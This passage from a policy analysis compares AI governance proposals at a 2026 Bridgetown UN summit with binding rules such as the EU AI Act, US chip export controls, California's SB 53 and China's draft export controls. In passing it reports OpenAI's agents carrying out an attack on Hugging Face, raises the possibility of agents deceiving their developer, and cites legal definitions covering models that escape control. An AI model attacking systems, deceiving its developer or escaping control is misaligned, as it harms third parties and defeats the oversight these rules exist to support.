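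Governments have solved a similar problem for objects that fall from space. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches a satellite is liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. An AI version would make the United States or China liable for damage caused by private companies, which neither is likely to accept. The signatories of the Paris Call went only as far as recognising that the law should settle who is responsible for damage across borders.

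A company could reject Barbados's terms by declining to sell to so small a market. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a group of 15 states, has agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI, according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-checker's record of the closing session. But its members together have fewer than 20 million people, most of them in Haiti. When a reporter asked whether small states need enforceable rules and whether Barbados would lead the effort, Mottley mentioned the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries that Barbados chairs. A common clause in the contracts of 77 governments would be much harder to refuse. In his message, Macron proposed a stronger measure, arguing that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. If the European Union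 did this, Barbados would benefit without having to bargain.

### A framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards, with basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
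- support so that every country can put the rest into practice.

He wanted countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses, as airlines do, and to use the same terms and comparable tests. He accepted that no single model of governance would suit every country.

The last item on the list combines the two framings by making help for poorer countries part of the safety system. The third, independent oversight, is the hardest to achieve. Gill had told reporters three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation" but something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. On that description, it is a template for national authorities and gives no one the power to oversee a laboratory in San Francisco. Oversight will depend on the company's consent, as it does now, unless a government requires it by law.

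In July, the Scientific Panel counted more than 40 sets of AI frameworks and ethical guidelines and found that hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. A new set would need something the others lack. Near-universal membership may be the best candidate, because a company that sells in 150 countries has reason to prefer one test to many.

Rules without legal force can still work if someone attaches consequences to them. The Financial Action Task Force, which rich countries founded to fight money laundering, issues non-binding recommendations. It also publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. Barbados was on one of the lists from 2020 to 2024 and changed its laws and supervision to get off it. That pressure worked because large financial centres applied it to smaller ones. An AI framework would have to work in the other direction, with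 most of the world pressing two powerful countries and their companies.

Guterres asked governments to develop the framework "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report. That year ends in the week of the G20 summit in Manchester. But he leaves office at the end of December 2026, and governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke, so the deadline binds no one. He said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to "maintain control of our world".

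AFP thought international regulation looked like little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is probably right, but Gill had already said the framework would not be regulation. Most governments could adopt a voluntary template without the two powers, but they could not oversee the companies that matter most without them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise argues that Britain's G20 plans need both countries' support.

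### Who would pay

The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building was proposed before the Bridgetown summit and was still only a proposal when the summit met. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options" (quoted in the UN's *Objective 5.9*). He responded with a report in July 2025. In New Delhi in February 2026 he set a target of 3 billion dollars, which, according to UN India, he called less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Global Issues reported that in July he said recommendations would follow soon and that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity.

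Guterres told reporters there that the General Assembly had proposed the fund. Verum Signal rated the claim unsupported because the proposal was his own. Governments had asked only about voluntary funding and had not committed to a fund.

Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several ways to raise or spend the money. AI development bonds would raise cash now, backed by donors' promises to pay later. Creditors could cancel a debt if the debtor spends the same amount on AI capacity. Development banks could finance projects alongside the fund, and digital asset exchanges could contribute. The fund could also release grants only as countries meet agreed targets, which would reassure donors but favour countries that already have enough staff to meet them.

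Three billion dollars divided evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77 would give each about 22 million. Britain's AI Security Institute spends more than three times that in a year. No poor country could build its own equivalent, so the money would go furthest in shared regional centres for testing and response.

Mottley warned reporters about voluntary funds, using Nepal as her example. After floods there in August 2026, the UN's fund for loss and damage from climate change set aside 20 million dollars, less than one per cent of the estimated cost of recovery. According to Verum Signal, Nepal also secured a separate 20 million from the same fund, so Mottley understated the help, but the total was still less than two per cent of the estimated cost.

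It is also unclear how much of an AI fund would go to safety. Guterres said at the closing session that the aim was to let developing countries "take full profits of AI". That is a good development goal, but if it guides the spending, the argument that building capacity is a form of protection will justify little of it.

### Where the two framings still conflict

Two statements from the day show the conflict that remains. Guterres said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Smith said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it had to spread faster, especially in the Global South. The two positions are compatible if developers slow down at the frontier while poorer countries adopt models that others have already examined. But Microsoft earns money from the spread and is also a partner in the race at the frontier.

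The conflict between access and caution returns with each new model. Suppose a hospital in Bridgetown wants an assistant that came out last month, and the regulator needs six months to test it. A health minister who sees lack of access as the harm will buy it now, while one who sees the model as the harm will wait. Extra testers might cut the wait to three weeks. The soundest version of Mottley's claim seems to be that capacity reduces what a country gives up by choosing either access or caution, but doesn't remove the choice.

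The combination clearly changed who set the agenda. Britain had once defined the subject for a group that included no Caribbean island state, but this time a Caribbean government hosted the meeting, and one of the round tables dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to give their view on rules that affect them, and here one of them chose the questions. The 250 delegates are weaker evidence that the combination brought in more countries, because they came from companies, universities and campaign groups as well as governments.

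Europeans accepted the combination too. Finland was one of the governments most worried about losing control of AI, but Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that its transport and communications ministry saw the main message as human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits reach people more evenly. Lulu Ranne, the Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish appeal. Although the hosts were most worried about access, Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

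The better test will be how many governments from the Global South sign the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, which few of them signed at its launch. If many African, Caribbean and Pacific governments now join, the argument about capacity will have attracted support that warnings alone had not.

The cost in precision is easier to see.

| Proposal | Who made it | Who would have to act | How exact it is | Legal force |
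|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework | Guterres | UN member states | A list of subjects and a one-year deadline | None intended |
| Global Fund | Guterres | Voluntary donors | A 3-billion-dollar target | None |
| Regional GPU pools | Participants | Governments, businesses, philanthropies | A "basic level" of computing power | None |
| More investment in capacity | Call to Action | Governments, companies, lenders, foundations | A general appeal | None |
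| Kill switch | Mottley | Companies that sell models | A condition of sale, with the terms still to write | Binding once in a contract or a law |
| Liability for a hacked bank | Mottley | Companies whose agents do the damage | One clear case | Binding once in a law |

The Norwegian-Finnish appeal had demanded "mandatory pre-deployment testing", while Guterres's framework would include "common approaches to testing". The combined framing is not solely to blame for this looser wording. A one-day meeting that negotiates nothing will produce loose language on any theme, and the Paris Call, which was almost entirely about security, also hedged its main promises. The two most exact proposals at Bridgetown came from Mottley, who was speaking as a customer. Neither needs consensus at the UN, and a group of small states could write the first into their next contracts.

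## The binding rules that exist and how they were justified

Governments have mostly used their own legislatures and ministries to write rules that give AI developers legal duties. No declaration from Bletchley Park to Bridgetown does this. Five sets of rules matter most for advanced AI: a Council of Europe treaty, the EU's AI Act, American controls on chip exports, three American state laws, and export controls that China proposed in October 2026. Governments had to give reasons for these rules, so we can compare the reasons with the duties.

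The comparison helps test two claims. Many campaigners assume that governments will accept binding rules only once they see AI as a threat to survival. Critics of security framing expect such framing to produce controls on rivals more readily than limits at home.

### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 its ministers adopted a Framework Convention on AI. The aim, set out in Article 1, is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the members negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Five of the 11 were Latin American and none was African.

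Parties must make sure that public bodies, and companies working for them, respect human rights when they use AI. They must also assess risks, offer remedies to people harmed by AI, and consider whether to ban some uses. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's duties to companies through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

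The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. These exemptions write into law the special rights that Wæver says come with the word "security". A government that uses AI to screen welfare claims is accountable for it under the treaty, but it may not be if an intelligence agency runs a similar system.

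Enforcement is weak. Parties report to a conference of all the parties, which has no inspectors and can't impose fines. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but the Dutch database recorded only one ratification, by the EU in May. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU joined on behalf of its 27 countries but is not itself a Council member, so the other ratifications have to come from states such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Uruguay became the first signatory from the Global South in September 2025.

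### Europe's AI Act: catastrophe as a product risk

The EU based its AI Act of 2024 mainly on its power to harmonise national laws so that products can move freely between member states. Article 1 lists the internal market first, then health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and the Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

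All developers of general-purpose models must document them, help the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must:

- evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave;
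- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the models against theft.

The Act's preamble lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models among the systemic risks. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. Negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. This is some of the best evidence that summit language can enter binding law. But the Parliament had already called for duties on model developers in June 2023, so the summit probably influenced the Act's wording more than the duties it imposes.

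Agreeing to the declaration did not commit governments to the rules either. Later in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, which had all joined it, argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models. They were worried about European developers, including Mistral.

The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or research before a product reaches the market. Developers of open models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their models carry systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

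The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, and models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, but it did not change these dates. A code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, finished writing it in July 2025, more than two months late. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

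The Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, so most of the companies with systemic-risk duties are American or Chinese. A hospital in Nairobi may get a safer model because of the Act, but developers send their incident reports to the EU, not to Kenya.

### American chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Exporters need a licence for listed chips, and people who deliberately break the rules can go to prison.

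The security argument has not always produced the same controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS called necessary to protect "national security and foreign policy interests". It exempted 18 allies and partners, capped chip exports to most other countries, and required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy on China too, agreeing to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), exporters had to show that enough chips remained for American buyers and submit the chips for export to outside testing in the United States.

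Chinese companies had been getting round the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and in November 2026 the administration acted against this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

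"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs. The rule counts data centres that work as one together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several sites. Centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

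In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop sensitive technology from being "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security", and that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule that somebody else wrote. The security framing seems to have moved the drafting closer to the president. It also let the government move unusually fast, releasing the rule on 16 November and putting it into force on the 19th, with public comments open until January.

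The timing of the November tightening has other explanations. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling, and that Trump was about to meet President Xi and often takes such steps before meetings with Beijing. The concern about China had not changed since January, when the administration relaxed the controls, so it can't by itself explain the tightening.

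### Countries in between

The November rule also requires licences for the most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that they have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporters file reports. A Malaysian company therefore has to apply for a licence to get chips that an American cloud company can install in Malaysia without one. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licensing.

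Malaysia has a lot to lose. It has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of investment in data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government said it would tell all 117 approved projects what they must do once Washington had formally explained the rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Singapore responded similarly, saying in a government statement that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, as quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026).

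On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the Malaysian parliament that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but that his government will not accept similar limits on investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its chip industry to advance, so it is complying with the rule without endorsing it. None of the five governments had a vote on the rule, and each must weigh its American suppliers against its Chinese customers.

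Whether countries that want their own computing power need a licence depends on where the machines are and who owns them. The location of a regional pool of chips in the Caribbean, such as participants proposed at Bridgetown, would not trigger a licence requirement, but a pool in Brazil would probably need a licence unless an American company owned it. BIS acknowledged the development argument in a 2024 rule that made it easier to supply trusted data centres abroad, writing that AI could widen access to health care, education and food. But the rule based access to the chips on whether the United States trusted the recipient, not on need.

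Belfield has proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries whose regulation of frontier AI met international safeguards could import the best chips. This would give countries a reason to regulate. Under the present controls, Malaysia would get no chips any sooner by imposing strict tests on developers. The Diffusion Rule went a little way towards Belfield's idea by offering chips to those that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

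### Catastrophic risk in three state laws

American states legislated on the danger that the federal government had left to voluntary agreements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. To meet the definition, the model must have given expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

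The legislature handled these dangers with the ordinary tools of business regulation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also includes a small development programme, a group set up to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others.

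New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

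These laws make some of the promises companies made at Seoul legally binding, but the companies still write their own frameworks and set their own thresholds. California's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The reporting duty in SB 53 also has gaps. Loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, but the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

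Politicians in Washington used national security to argue against laws regulating AI. After the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, in the name of American dominance in AI. Abiri argues that this view of AI as a race also reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

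### China's draft export controls

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft on 16 October 2026 that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

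The justification combines national security with concern about misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the ministry mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and so threaten critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July. But Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine trade management that was not aimed at any country, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) paired security with a commitment to openness.

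The exemptions are wide. The draft would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, or technology that is already public. Open-source exports and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad would get simplified licences. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the draft came out. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to an account linked to state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

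The distinction between a service and a technology matters a good deal to developing countries. The Chinese models that a university in Laos can already download would stay available, but access to a new model containing restricted technology would depend on an official in Beijing, just as access to American chips depends on an official in Washington.

### Do binding rules need securitization?

| | Reason given | Who has the duty | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
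|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | States | None in the treaty | Five ratifications needed; one by June |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Internal market, health, safety, rights | Developers that sell in the EU | Fines; withdrawal of the model | Duties in force; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| American chip controls | National security | Exporters | Fines, prison, loss of trading rights | In force; latest rule open to comment |
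| California, New York, Illinois | Catastrophic risk to the public | Large frontier developers | Civil fines | California in force; the others from January 2027 |
| China's draft controls | National security, misuse | Exporters | Under existing trade law | Draft; registration already required |

Binding rules on AI can be made without securitization in the strict sense. The EU regulated frontier models as products, and California and New York regulated them with bills that passed through committees, were amended and were signed by a governor.

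Campaigners can fairly answer that somebody first had to draw legislators' attention to catastrophe. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk chapter take their subjects from the same warnings as the Bletchley agenda, and both would probably look different without them. But those warnings mostly worked as risk-based framing. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that legislators need to take a danger seriously before they write rules about it.

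Rules framed around security did take effect faster. The chip rule took effect three days after publication, while the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission's first proposal, and the treaty still lacked four ratifications two years after its adoption. Fast rules can also be easy to reverse. A president can undo them alone, as Trump did with the Diffusion Rule and Biden's reporting duty, whereas repealing SB 53 would take another vote of the legislature.

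### Rivals first, with one large exception

The American record fits the second claim well. Biden's reporting duty rested on a national security statute and bound American developers, but it lasted only 15 months. The controls on China have lasted more than four years under presidents of both parties, though Trump loosened them. The November rule tightened access to chips for Chinese companies but abolished the licence requirement for exporting model weights, which would have restricted American developers.

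Export controls cost the country that imposes them, since Nvidia loses sales, but that loss is a side effect. The chip rules don't require American companies to test a model before using it. The rules in Europe and the three states that require developers to assess their own models are justified in terms of health, safety and the public.

China is the exception. Its first binding rules on algorithms and AI, which date from 2021 to 2023, apply to Chinese companies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling information was a central goal. Beijing regards unwelcome content as a threat to stability, so its security concerns led to strict limits at home. Governments seem to restrain whoever they see as the threat, using export controls against rivals and domestic rules when they fear what their own companies might spread. A government that came to fear its own developers' AI agents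 more than a rival's might therefore restrict them on security grounds. China's rules still leave the state itself free, as do the national security exemptions in the European texts, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the nuclear powers' own duty to disarm vague.

Limits on presidential power may also explain the American pattern, regardless of how a president talks about AI. The executive can issue an export rule without Congress and without waiting for comments, but a lasting duty on domestic developers needs a statute, which Congress has not passed.

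The reasons given in these texts also depend on what each issuing body had the legal power to cite, so they may not be the reasons that persuaded anybody. The EU had to use its market powers because member states keep responsibility for national security. An American state has no foreign policy to cite. BIS has to cite security or foreign policy because the law that empowers it requires such grounds.

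Five sets of rules are too few to separate the effect of framing from the effects of mandate, party or the size of a country's AI industry. They are also not independent, since the EU will carry out the treaty through the AI Act. Governments adopted or formally proposed all five, so a fair test would also include failures such as SB 1047 and examine how their sponsors justified them. No one can yet say whether the rules make AI safer, because the newest laws have not taken effect and the Commission has barely begun to enforce the AI Act.

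None of the five starts from the development framing, but that reflects the choice of cases. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, refers to both AI development and trust in its title, and its safety duties cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws in late 2025. Governments that want more AI do sometimes impose binding rules on its developers, and a study of these three laws could show how much those governments were willing to require.
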